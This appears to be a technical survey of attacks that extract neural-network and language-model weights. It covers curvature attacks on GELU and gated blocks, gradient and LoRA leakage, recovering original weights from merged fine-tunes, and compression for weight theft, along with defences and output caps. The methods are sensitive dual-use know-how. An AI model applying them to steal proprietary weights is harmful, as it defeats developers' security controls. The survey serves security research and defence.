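To find a crease, the attacker compares the slopes at the two ends of a random line segment. If they differ, a neuron switches somewhere in between, and the attacker can locate the point by repeatedly halving the segment.

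After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the second and repeat the process, but small errors grow from layer to layer. In Carlini and colleagues' work, an error of about 10⁻⁶ in the first layer became 10⁻⁴ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third, so they refined each layer before moving on. They assumed 64-bit arithmetic, complete freedom to choose inputs, and knowledge of the network's architecture.

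Their largest target was a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 weights. The attack took less than an hour and about 3 million queries, or 30 per weight, and the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 0.00000004. In general, though, their method for finding the signs took exponential time. Canales-Martínez and colleagues found a polynomial-time method in 2024 and extracted a ReLU network with 1.2 million weights, according to *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026).

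### Attacks that see only labels

Other researchers have tried to extract networks that return only a predicted label, such as "cat". Suppose the example block reports only whether its output is above 3. The boundary between the two answers passes through (1, 2) and bends there because the first neuron switches on. The attacker can learn from the bend that the slopes are in the ratio 1 to 1 on one side and 7 to −2 on the other, but not how large they are. The attacker therefore can't subtract one side's slopes from the other's, and has to combine several bends caused by the same neuron.

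Each answer also carries little information, at most about 3.3 bits if there are ten possible labels. *Extraction meets Distillation*, an October 2026 paper, set out to attack networks of this kind with 32 to 832 hidden neurons. It discloses six points at which its software reads information that labels would not provide:

- the gap between the network's top scores
- exact gradients of the scores
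- hidden activations
- the true weights of earlier layers
- the true weights of the neuron it is trying to recover, to correct the scale and check the result
- the true weights and biases, to work out signs

The software did much worse without this help. On one network with 256 hidden neurons, it recovered the directions of 142 neurons when it could read the score gaps and 24 when it couldn't. In another test, using reconstructed weights instead of the true ones in the sign step reduced the share of correct signs from 69% to 46%, which is no better than guessing.

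The finished copies in that second test still agreed with the originals on 99.7% of inputs on average, so a high rate of agreement is poor evidence that an attacker has recovered the weights. For a network that classifies small photographs, the software recovered 807 of 832 directions, but the copy agreed with the original only 58% of the time. The paper does not establish an attack that works from labels alone, and even with the extra help, the first stage used between 0.7 million and 12 million labels for each of the smaller networks.

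### Curvature in smooth blocks

Carlini and colleagues noted that their attack would fail on a network whose nonlinear function has no straight pieces. Many transformers now use smooth functions such as GELU and SiLU, which resemble ReLU but curve where it has a corner. In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology use this curvature to recover the directions of a block's incoming weights from second differences.

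A second difference compares an output with its neighbours on both sides:

(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²

The second difference is zero for a straight line and larger for a sharper curve. A similar formula with four queries measures how the output curves when two inputs change together.

For a single neuron, these measurements are always in proportion to the products of its weights. A neuron with weights (2, −1) has curvatures in the ratio 4 : −2 : 1, because 2 × 2 = 4, 2 × −1 = −2 and −1 × −1 = 1. A block's output adds up the curvatures of all its neurons, and each output coordinate mixes them in different amounts. Here is an example with two neurons and two outputs:

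| | x₁ alone | x₁ and x₂ together | x₂ alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with weights (2, −1) | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Neuron with weights (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First output | 5 | −1 | 2 |
| Second output | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The attacker sees only the last two rows. In a row that comes from a single neuron, the square of the middle number equals the product of the other two. Neither output passes this test, but two combinations of them do: the second output minus the first, which is (1, 1, 1), and twice the first minus the second, which is (4, −2, 1). Only these combinations and their multiples pass, so the attacker has found both neurons. The sign of the weights is still unknown, because (−2, 1) would give the same curvatures as (2, −1).

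Hasan and Vassilev tested the method on small image-recognition transformers they had trained themselves. Each feed-forward block had 64 inputs, 64 outputs and 128 hidden neurons. Measuring every curvature around one point takes one query at the point, two for each input and four for each pair of inputs. The total is 2d² + 1 queries for d inputs, or 8,193 for 64 inputs. Each query returns all 64 outputs, so the same queries give the curvature of every output.

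The attackers then combined the outputs into 16 random mixtures and used an optimisation program to find 128 directions that explained them all. They scored each direction by its alignment with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is a right angle. The average was 0.919 for GELU and 0.940 for SiLU, and about nine in ten directions scored above 0.9. An alignment of 0.9 is about 26 degrees off, so this attack is much less precise than the ReLU attack.

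Counting unknowns shows that at least five mixtures are necessary. With four, the program could fit the measurements closely but found the wrong directions.

Hasan and Vassilev next used 12,000 ordinary inputs and their outputs to fit the rest of the block, keeping the recovered directions fixed. When they replaced the original block with the copy, the network made the same predictions as before 92.8% of the time for GELU and 95.0% for SiLU. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point or less. These figures are less impressive than they look, because the rest of the network was the original, and ordinary training on 12,000 examples might also have produced a good copy of such a small block.

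For a block with 4,096 inputs, 2d² + 1 is 33,554,433 queries. With 4,096 outputs per query at 16 bits each, the results would take up about 275 gigabytes, roughly 4,000 times the data needed to solve for a linear layer of the same width. These numbers come from arithmetic alone, and nobody has shown that the method works at that width, where the program would typically have to separate more than 10,000 directions.

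### Gated blocks from Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Hasan and Vassilev left out gated blocks, which many current language models use. Each hidden unit of a gated block computes two weighted sums of the input, called the gate and the value. It applies the smooth function to the gate only, then multiplies the result by the value. Shi and Fu developed an attack on these blocks at about the same time.

Attacks on gated units also start from second differences. A gated unit's curvature includes products of the gate's weights with one another and with the value's weights, but no products of the value's weights with one another. A search for the pattern that a single set of weights leaves can therefore pick out the gates.

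To find the remaining weights, the attacker queries pairs of opposite inputs, x and −x. Take a unit with one input, a value weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1. These are its outputs if it uses SiLU and the gate weight is either 2 or −2:

| Gate weight | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 | Sum | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.285 | 0.715 | 6.000 | 4.570 |
| −2 | −0.715 | −5.285 | −6.000 | 4.570 |

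Subtracting the outputs gives the same result for either sign of the gate, so the attacker can estimate the sizes of the weights before knowing that sign. The attacker can then determine the sign from the sum of the outputs. In a block with thousands of units, the sums form a system of linear equations in the unknown signs.

Shi and Fu tested the attack on blocks from open models, first with 64-bit arithmetic. The error is the difference between the copy's output and the original's, relative to the size of the original's output:

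| Model | Inputs covered | Outputs covered | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, six layers | 1,024 of 1,024 | 128 of 1,024 | below 0.001% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, one layer | 256 of 2,048 | 128 of 2,048 | 0.20% |
| Gemma-3-1B, one layer | 1,152 of 1,152 | 1,152 of 1,152 | 0.49% |

For Gemma, about 60% of the larger weights matched the stored values exactly, and about 90% were within one rounding step. The errors were measured on random inputs, which may not resemble the activations that real text produces.

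For a Qwen layer, the basic attack on 192 inputs took 9.9 million queries, and extending it to all 1,024 inputs raised the total to about 28.5 million. Shi and Fu estimate that the attack would take between 27 hours, for the basic version at 10 milliseconds per query, and 33 days, for the extended version at 100 milliseconds per query.

### Rounding and noise

Second differences magnify small errors, so an obvious defence is to make the outputs less precise. Hasan and Vassilev tried rounding them to four decimal places and, separately, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001. Either change ruined the attack at their usual step size, h = 0.01.

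A larger step restored it. Rounding to four places can move an output by 0.00005, and so can change the top line of the second difference by up to 0.0002. Dividing by 0.01² turns this into an error of up to 2, but dividing by 0.3² leaves an error of only about 0.002. These are the average alignments for one GELU network:

| Step | With rounding | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
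| 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

An attacker can choose the step size without knowing the true weights by trying several, at 8,193 queries each, and keeping the one whose measurements the program fits best. Coarser outputs would make the defence work better because they would require a larger step, and a step that is too large no longer measures the curvature at one point. Hasan and Vassilev tested only one level of rounding and one of noise, and do not claim that stronger rounding or noise would fail to stop the attack.

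Shi and Fu's results suggest that lower precision protects the exact weights better than it protects the block's behaviour. They computed a Qwen block in 64-bit arithmetic and rounded only its outputs. At the same early stage of the attack, the median error was about 0.08% without rounding, 0.8% with 32-bit outputs and 1.9% with 16-bit FP16 outputs. With BF16, a coarser 16-bit format, the attack worked only after they relaxed its rule for accepting directions, and the error was 8%.

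They also attacked four models that used lower precision throughout the calculation, covering 192 inputs in each case:

| Model | Arithmetic | Median error | Lowest alignment of a gate direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-v1.1-small | 32-bit | 0.31% | 0.998 |
| AMD-Llama-135M | TF32, a shortened 32-bit format | 0.87% | 0.26 |
| Kshana-170M | FP16 | 0.87% | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | BF16 | 4.6% | 0.05 |

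None of these four runs reproduced every stored weight. In the BF16 run, only 2.2% of the recovered weights were exactly right. The median alignment was above 0.999 for all four models, so the attack found most gate directions accurately, but it missed a few in every model except T5. The models differ in more than their arithmetic, so the table is weak evidence about the effect of precision.

It is unclear whether a 4.6% error would matter to a thief. Errors could build up from one block to the next, and Shi and Fu did not test whether a whole model made of recovered blocks would still work.

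### Attention

Attention is the other main part of a transformer, and the evidence on recovering it is so far mathematical. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model with a single attention head that takes a sequence of vectors and returns one number. The head gives each token a score, uses softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the tokens' values. The secrets are a vector v, which determines the values, and a matrix W, which combines the query and key matrices and determines the scores.

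Very short inputs make the token values and the score matrix W easy to find. If the input contains a single token, its weight must be 1, so the output is that token's value. Suppose the attacker learns this way that the token (1, 0) has a value of 2 and the token (0, 1) has a value of 1. The attacker then submits the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 1) together. Their values are 3 and 1, and the output is 2.5, so the first token's weight must be 0.75. Softmax gives that weight when the first score exceeds the second by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1, and for these tokens that difference is one entry of W.

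Repeating this for every entry takes d² + d queries, or about 16.8 million for a width of 4,096. Real attention heads are narrower than the model, which limits the rank of W. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that the number of queries then needs to grow only in proportion to the width times the rank. That product is about 520,000 for a width of 4,096 and a rank of 128, though the number of queries could be a constant multiple of it.

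The attacker can estimate the weights from inexact answers, but the permitted error shrinks as the model gets wider. Opposite inputs also help when a ReLU block without biases follows the attention head. Subtracting the output for −X from the output for X removes the effect of the ReLU, and the attacker can then find W as before.

An attacker who chooses the inputs can't recover the weights of every multi-head layer. If two heads have identical score matrices, only the sum of their value vectors affects the output, so the attacker can't tell how the sum is divided between them. This may matter less in practice, because the heads of a typical trained model are unlikely to have identical score matrices, and an attacker could use any division that gives the right sum.

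### Jobs that give access to one block

The attacks on smooth and gated feed-forward blocks require an attacker who can send any list of numbers directly into one block and read its output. Chatbot users can't do this because their text passes through many layers before it reaches the block, and they see only the final result after later layers have processed the block's output. Shi and Fu state that deriving a block's outputs from the model's final outputs remains unsolved.

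Some interpretability research comes closer to this kind of access. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation, usually with one from a different prompt, to see which parts of the model affect its answer. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to an activation to change the model's behaviour. A job that did either and also saved the next block's output would give the researcher a chosen input and its exact output. This comparison is an inference from how the attacks work, and neither Hasan and Vassilev nor Shi and Fu tested a patching or steering job.

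A steering experiment might run the model with a vector added, left out and subtracted, which are the three queries in a second difference. But the results for one vector give the curvature in only one direction, and the attack used 8,193 queries even for a block with 64 inputs.

It also matters whether the researcher changes the activation before or after normalisation. Transformers usually normalise an activation before it enters a feed-forward block. Hasan and Vassilev warn that normalisation adds its own curvature, which an attacker would have to separate from the block's. Normalisation would also interfere with Shi and Fu's method, which relies on comparing very small inputs with very large ones, by making those inputs nearly the same size. A job that could change the activation after normalisation would avoid both problems.

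If the job could also save the activations inside the block, least squares would recover each matrix from ordinary text, and there would be no need to choose the inputs.

Shi and Fu suggest that services restrict direct access to blocks, limit the number of queries, return less precise outputs, and look for the patterns of opposite and slightly shifted inputs that the attack needs. Of these defenses, they tested only lower precision. In a research environment where staff review submitted code, they might notice a program that changes every pair of inputs in turn, but they could not ban all small changes to activations without blocking ordinary steering experiments.

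## What gradients and fine-tuned adapters reveal

To measure the slopes of a block with 4,096 inputs, an attacker who sees only its outputs needs 4,097 queries, one at the starting point and one more for each input, after changing it slightly. Software with access to the model's internals calculates the same slopes in one pass and can save them as a gradient.

Researchers use two kinds of gradient. One is the rate at which a model's output changes as each input changes, which helps explain the model's answer. The other is the rate at which the model's error changes as each weight changes, which training uses to adjust the weights.

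### Gradients with respect to the input

The output of the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ rises by 2 for each unit added to x₁ and falls by 1 for each unit added to x₂, so its gradient at every input is (2, −1), the model's weights. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) points out that a single gradient reveals the weights of any linear model. Logistic regression takes one more step, because turning the weighted sum into a probability p multiplies the gradient by p(1 − p). If the model returns 0.8 with the gradient (0.32, −0.16), dividing the gradient by 0.8 × 0.2 gives the weights (2, −1).

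The final layer of a language model is also linear. A token's logit is the final activation multiplied by that token's row of the layer's weight matrix, so the gradient of the logit with respect to that activation is the row itself. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 32,000 gradients, one for each token's logit, would give the matrix exactly as the developer stored it, whatever the input text. Carlini and colleagues could recover it from logits only up to a change of basis. Gradients with respect to earlier activations are harder to use because they mix the weights of all the layers in between.

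In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, the gradient stays constant until a neuron switches on or off. In the earlier block with two neurons, the gradient changes from (1, 1) to (7, −2) when the first neuron switches on. The difference, (6, −3), is three times that neuron's weights.

Milli and colleagues' algorithm draws a random line through the space of inputs, along which each neuron normally switches once. The attacker finds each switching point by repeated halving, as in the attack without gradients, and subtracts the gradient on one side from the gradient on the other. This gives every neuron's weights up to scale and sign. To find the signs, the attacker collects 2h ordinary outputs, where h is the number of neurons, and solves a set of linear equations. The total number of queries grows in proportion to h log h, regardless of the number of inputs. With outputs alone, the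 same method needs about d times as many queries, where d is the number of inputs.

The proof assumes that the neurons' weights are linearly independent, so there can't be more neurons than inputs. Feed-forward blocks in transformers usually have several times more neurons than inputs. Milli and colleagues also leave open whether their result extends to deeper networks.

For larger networks, they trained copies to match the original's gradients as well as its outputs. These are the numbers of queries they needed for similar accuracy:

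| Original model | With gradients | With outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| One-layer digit classifier | 1 | 784 |
| Convolutional network for digits | 10 | 1,000 |
| Convolutional network for small photographs | 100 | 10,000 |

Gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold for two larger image classifiers, VGG11 and ResNet-18. Replacing each gradient with an average over slightly altered inputs made practically no difference.

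Only the one-layer copy recovers the model's weights; the others are functional copies. Counting queries exaggerates the advantage of gradients when the attacker is limited by how much data can leave. A gradient for a 784-pixel image contains 784 numbers, so copying the one-layer classifier takes about 784 released numbers with either method.

Later attacks have also used gradients to reduce the number of queries. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 attacks that use explanations of a model's decisions, describes one that reached 81% accuracy on small photographs with 2.5 million queries. A comparable attack without gradients needed 20 million.

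In *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023) attacked a model whose first layers run on a client's computer while a server keeps the rest secret. The server does not answer prediction queries, but it returns gradients so that the client can train its part. With five layers on the server, the attack produced a copy with over 90% accuracy, less than two percentage points below the original. A research job that sets an activation halfway through a model and saves the gradient there would have similar access.

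### Gradients with respect to the weights

A linear layer y = Wx has one weight for each pair of an input and an output. Let δ, the error signal, be the list of rates at which the error L changes as each output changes. Raising the weight w₁₂ slightly raises the first output by x₂ times as much, so the error changes at a rate of δ₁x₂. For the whole matrix:

dL/dW = δx'

*LoGRA* (2026), a training method that stores compressed gradients, computes them from the same two lists. Suppose the input is (3, 1) and the error signal is (0.2, −0.4):

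| | Input 3 | Input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error signal 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Error signal −0.4 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

Each row of the gradient is a multiple of the input, and each column is a multiple of the error signal. One token's gradient therefore reveals both lists, but only up to scale, because the input (6, 2) and the error signal (0.1, −0.2) would give the same table. It doesn't reveal the layer's weights, since any weight matrix with the same input and error signal would have the same gradient.

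The weights come into it when the analyst has gradients for two successive layers, because training software passes the error signal backwards through W. Each ReLU neuron in the lower layer that is on receives the error signals from above, multiplied by the weights that connect it to them. Suppose W has the rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), as in the earlier example, and both lower neurons are on. These are the signals for two tokens:

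| Error signal above W | Error signal below W |
|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.4) | (0.2, −1.4) |
| (0.1, 0.3) | (0.35, 0.8) |

The first entries below W give two equations for the first column:

0.2w₁₁ − 0.4w₂₁ = 0.2

0.1w₁₁ + 0.3w₂₁ = 0.35

The solution is 2 and 0.5, and the other entries give −1 and 3 in the same way. For this calculation, the analyst has to know the scales, which is possible if, for example, the job also saved the activations. Without the scales, each token adds one unknown ratio, but this matters little if the token also supplies thousands of equations. The analyst can then determine W except for a single overall factor.

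By this count, gradients for 4,096 tokens could be enough to recover a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, though it could take more tokens if the neurons are often off. Adding activations has a limited benefit because the two sets of equations overlap. With both gradients and activations for 2,048 tokens, an analyst has three-quarters of the independent equations needed, but getting the rest still takes 4,096 tokens in total.

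### Gradients summed over a batch

Training software usually adds up the gradients for all the tokens in a batch. If the second token's input was (1, 2), its gradient has the rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.6). Adding the first token's gradient gives the rows (0.7, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.2). These rows are not multiples of each other, and infinitely many combinations of inputs and error signals add up to them. The analyst can still find the directions that the inputs span when the batch has fewer tokens than the layer's width, but normally can't when the batch is larger.

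However, summing doesn't remove every equation for the weights. Jagielski and colleagues noted that doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The error must therefore stay the same too, which forces a relationship between the gradients. For a neuron with incoming weights p and q and one outgoing weight v:

p × (gradient for p) + q × (gradient for q) = v × (gradient for v)

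This holds for a batch of any size. For the neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weight 3, a batch with inputs (2, 1) and (3, 1) and error signals of 1 and 2 has summed gradients that give 24p + 9q = 13v. Another batch, with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) and an error signal of 1 for each, gives 6p + 3q = 3v. Together these equations show that p, q and v are in the ratio 2 : −1 : 3.

The value and outgoing weights in a gated block have the same relationship. If the block is 4,096 wide, each unit has 8,192 of these weights, so summed gradients from 8,191 batches could determine them up to a common factor. Those gradients would take about 134 megabytes per unit at 16 bits per number, or 1.3 terabytes for 10,000 units. This estimate comes from algebra alone, and gradients from ordinary text may be too similar or too coarsely rounded for the equations to be useful.

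Published attacks on weight gradients have mostly targeted the training data. *Analyzing Inference Privacy Risks Through Gradients in Machine Learning* (2024) cites reconstructions of images, text, tables and speech. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* describes gradients as a way to extract a model's parameters, particularly in collaborative training. But participants often receive the weights anyway, so that setting is a poor guide to what someone without the weights could recover.

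### What an adapter contains

If B and A are the two small matrices of a LoRA adapter, the fine-tuned layer uses, apart from a fixed scaling factor:

W' = W + BA

An adapter file contains B and A but not W. Anyone could add the same BA to a different matrix of the same shape, so the adapter alone does not limit what W could be. The adapter can carry information about W only because its training depends on the whole model.

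*Randomized Asymmetric Chain of LoRA* (2024) describes the usual starting point, where A is random and B is zero. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradient for B is GA' and the gradient for A is B'G. Since B is zero, the first step leaves A unchanged. With ordinary gradient descent and a step size of η, the step sets B to:

B = −ηGA'

Suppose G has the rows (0.7, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.2), A is (1, 2) and the step size is 0.1. Then GA' is (1.5, −0.5), and B becomes (−0.15, 0.05). An analyst who knows A and the step size can recover GA' from B, which gives two equations for the four entries of G.

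A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix gives 65,536 equations for a gradient with 16.8 million entries. If the analyst repeated the first step 256 times on the same batch, each time with a different random A, the adapters would reveal the entire gradient. An environment that blocked full gradients but released one-step adapters would therefore offer little extra protection. The Adam optimiser would make the gradient harder to recover, because its first step moves almost every entry up or down by the same amount and so reveals mainly the signs of GA'.

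*Stochastic Projections and Rank-Aware Learning Rates for Federated LoRA* (2026) shows that if A stays frozen, the gradient for B is a projection like this at every step. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) finds that when A changes too, the same expression is the largest part of the update over a short period with small steps. But a finished adapter combines many such steps, and the gradient changes after each one.

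Finished adapters carry some trace of W. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, found that BA is more strongly correlated with W than a random matrix is, and that BA mainly amplifies directions that are present in W but not prominent. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) compared features in activations instead of weights and found little overlap, with an average angle of about 74 degrees between the adapter's directions and the base model's. Neither result gives a way to calculate W, and the comparison in *LoRA* required access to it.

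It is unknown whether many finished adapters could determine W. At rank 16, 128 adapters contain as many numbers as a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, but their entries depend on W through thousands of nonlinear training steps, so they do not give simple equations for W. *TrustErase* (2026) reports the closest experiment, an attempt to reconstruct a secret matrix used to build several released adapters. The attempt failed because many different matrices fitted the adapters about equally well. That secret matrix was part of the adapters themselves, so the failure is only weak evidence about W.

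An adapter can also contain part of the base model by design. *LoREnc* (2026) protects a model by moving some of its strongest components into the adapters and encrypting the adapters, which would otherwise expose the model.

### Recovering the original from merged models

After fine-tuning, a developer can add BA to W and save only the sum, W'. This merged model works on its own, so anyone who has it already has most of what a thief would want. Only the original W remains secret, and it may lack the safety training that the developer added.

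Anyone who has both a merged model and its adapter can subtract the adapter to recover the original weights. *Scale-QLoRA* (2026) restored an 8-billion-weight Llama model this way, with all 6 gigabytes identical to the original. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that an attacker who has several merged models made from the same original can recover its weights without the adapters.

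Subtracting one merged model from another removes W:

(W + B₁A₁) − (W + B₂A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₂A₂

The result would be the same for any W, so this subtraction cannot reveal it. But it does show that the two models differ in only a few directions, because the rank of the difference is at most the sum of the adapters' ranks. Here is a small example in which each fine-tune changes one row of a matrix:

| | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
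|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | (3, 0, 4) | (0, 3, 1) | (5, 2, −2) |
| Model 2 | (2, −1, 4) | (1, 3, 3) | (5, 2, −2) |
| Model 3 | (2, −1, 4) | (0, 3, 1) | (5, 1, 0) |

With only models 1 and 2, the attacker can see that the top and middle rows differ but not which version of each is original. With all three, each original row appears twice, so the attacker can identify it. Real adapters change combinations of rows, but similar algebra can identify those combinations. In exact arithmetic, three merged models are enough to recover the original weights if the adapters' directions are independent, which requires the width to be at least three times the rank.

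Horwitz and colleagues used an iterative method that needed more models but no training data. It first estimates W as the average of the merged matrices. It then subtracts this estimate from each merged matrix and keeps only the strongest patterns in what remains, up to the adapter's rank. Subtracting those patterns from the merged matrices and averaging again gives a better estimate. The method repeats these steps 300 times for the image models and 1,000 times for a language model.

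The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. In hundreds of tests, Horwitz and colleagues worked them out correctly from the ranks of the differences between merged models. The same check identifies a model fine-tuned from a different original, because its difference from the others has full rank.

They tested the attack on public models so that they could compare the results with the true weights:

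| Original model | Adapter rank | Merged models used | Typical weight error before the attack | Typical weight error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 16 | 5 | 0.005 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32 | 5 | 0.0003 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, instruction tuning | 64 | 12 | 0.00005 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, preference tuning | 64 | 8 | 0.00001 | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The error before the attack is the difference between a single merged model and the original. These figures come from averages on a logarithmic scale, which give little weight to the few layers the attack recovered badly. The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a scale of visual difference where 0 means identical, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion scored 0.009, compared with 0.514 for the fine-tuned models.

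The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public marketplace, so the attack doesn't depend on carefully matched fine-tunes. A cluster of ordinary graphics cards could recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes. But higher ranks make the attack harder. In one series of tests on the Vision Transformer, the typical error was about 2 × 10⁻⁸ at rank 8 but 0.004 at rank 32, almost as large as before the attack.

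Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence but suggested that developers might change training so that an attacker would need an impractical number of models. Rounding might also help, because rounding errors do not have low rank. *Scale-QLoRA* found that rounding a merged model back to four bits per weight destroyed information, so nobody could rebuild the original from that file. But several rounded models together might reveal more than one.

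As of late 2026, no attack seems to have extended this result to ordinary fine-tuning, which can change a matrix in every direction. *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) attacked TaylorMLP, another way of releasing altered weights, which publishes feed-forward weights in a disguised form. The attack recovered those weights in less than ten minutes for a model with 13 billion weights.

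### What adapters reveal about their training data

Adapters reveal less about W than about the data used to train them. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many images someone had used to fine-tune Stable Diffusion. Smaller datasets tend to produce larger adapter weights, probably because the model overfits to them faster. The attacker trains adapters on datasets of known sizes, then finds the ones whose singular values best match those of the target adapter.

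| Possible dataset sizes | Exact size correct | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 images | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1 to 50 images | 86% | 1.48 images |
| 1 to 1,000 images | 92% | 42 images |

The larger ranges are easier than they look, because the method chose from only six possible sizes in the range up to 50 and five in the range up to 1,000.

Adapters also contain information about the subject of their training data. *W2T* (2026) used adapter weights alone to infer attributes of training images and to predict how well an adapter would perform. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) identified the field that training text came from, including for datasets that were not used to train its classifier. The weights gave a weaker signal than the fine-tuned model's activations and answers did. *WARP* (2026) used the weights of small fine-tuned language models to estimate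 the proportions of different kinds of text in their training data, with an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small.

More specific attacks try to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) tested these attacks on fine-tuned language models and found that penalising large weights during training, a common way to reduce overfitting, gave no useful protection. *MineGrad* (2026) recovered sensitive fine-tuning data from adapter gradients, but the attacker first had to tamper with the model and the adapters.

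An adapter's size limits how much it can disclose. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures how much an adapter can store using random 64-token sequences, each containing 704 bits of information. A rank-16 adapter for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix occupies about 2.1 million bits at 16 bits per number, so it can store at most about 3,000 of these sequences. A model usually has adapters on many matrices, so the limit for a complete adapter file is much higher.

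Differential privacy can protect the training examples. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) describes a differentially private version of LoRA in which A is random and frozen, so only B depends on the data. The method limits the size of each example's gradient for B and adds noise to the average of these limited gradients. The privacy guarantee doesn't cover the base model, because the method treats W as fixed.

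## Adding up the outputs of many jobs on one model

Most attacks on weights use only one or two kinds of output. A research environment for a secret model would release many kinds, to many teams, over several years. Nobody appears to have tested what such a collection would reveal about a full-size model, but the total size of the outputs sets a firm limit on what an attacker could learn from them. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, an attacker cannot have stolen more than that. So anyone who recovers the exact weights must have received at least as many bits as the weights take up after the best possible compression, minus whatever information they already had.

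Research outputs can reach that size quickly. Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, saved the activations of an open model, LLaMA-2-7B, as it answered 15,000 questions about short passages. For each response they kept vectors from 32 layers for up to 96 tokens, with 4,096 numbers in each vector and 2 bytes for each number:

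32 × 96 × 4,096 × 2 = 25,165,824 bytes

That is about 25 megabytes for roughly 70 words. A model with 8 billion weights at 16 bits each takes 16 gigabytes, so about 640 of these responses would be the same size as the model. All 15,000 responses total about 377 gigabytes.

This is only a count, and having 16 gigabytes of activations is very different from having the weights. Salehmohamed and colleagues filled the unused space after short responses with zeros, which carry no information. Many of the remaining numbers are redundant. The vectors also come from different layers with nonlinear steps in between, and nobody has shown how to solve the resulting equations for a whole language model.

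The count can understate the risk to a single matrix. 67 megabytes of vectors, from only 43 responses of 96 tokens each, could be enough to solve for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. A cap of 10 gigabytes would guarantee that nobody could recover all 16 gigabytes of an incompressible model, but it wouldn't protect any particular matrix.

### Compressed weights

Real weights can be compressed, so the safe cap is lower than the size of the file. Developers often run models at 8 or 4 bits per weight instead of 16. A thief can compress the weights further, because a stolen copy doesn't have to run efficiently in its compressed form.

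In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much further. Their method splits each matrix into small groups of weights and replaces each group with the nearest entry in a short list of typical groups. It then compresses the remaining errors in the same way, up to four times. After decompressing the weights, they trained the model briefly to repair the damage. These are its scores on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, where guessing gets about 25%:

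| Model | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 55.5% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 54.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 65.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 48.5% |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model was about 14 times smaller than the original and lost only 1.6 percentage points. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the training did not supply the missing knowledge. The larger model lost 22 points at 1.5 bits, but Brown and colleagues repaired it with 50 million tokens instead of a billion, so the two results are hard to compare.

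They also suggest that large models may compress by a factor of 100 or more, but the evidence for this is much weaker. They compressed Llama-3-70B to as little as 0.1 bits per weight with low error in the weights, but did not test whether the compressed model could still answer questions.

At 1.15 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 1.15 gigabytes, the size of 46 of the activation files instead of 640. At 0.1 bits per weight, it would be the size of four files. Analysts who see only outputs can't compress weights they don't have, and the known attacks on activations and logits need far more data than this. But to guarantee protection against every possible attack, an environment has to set its cap below the compressed size.

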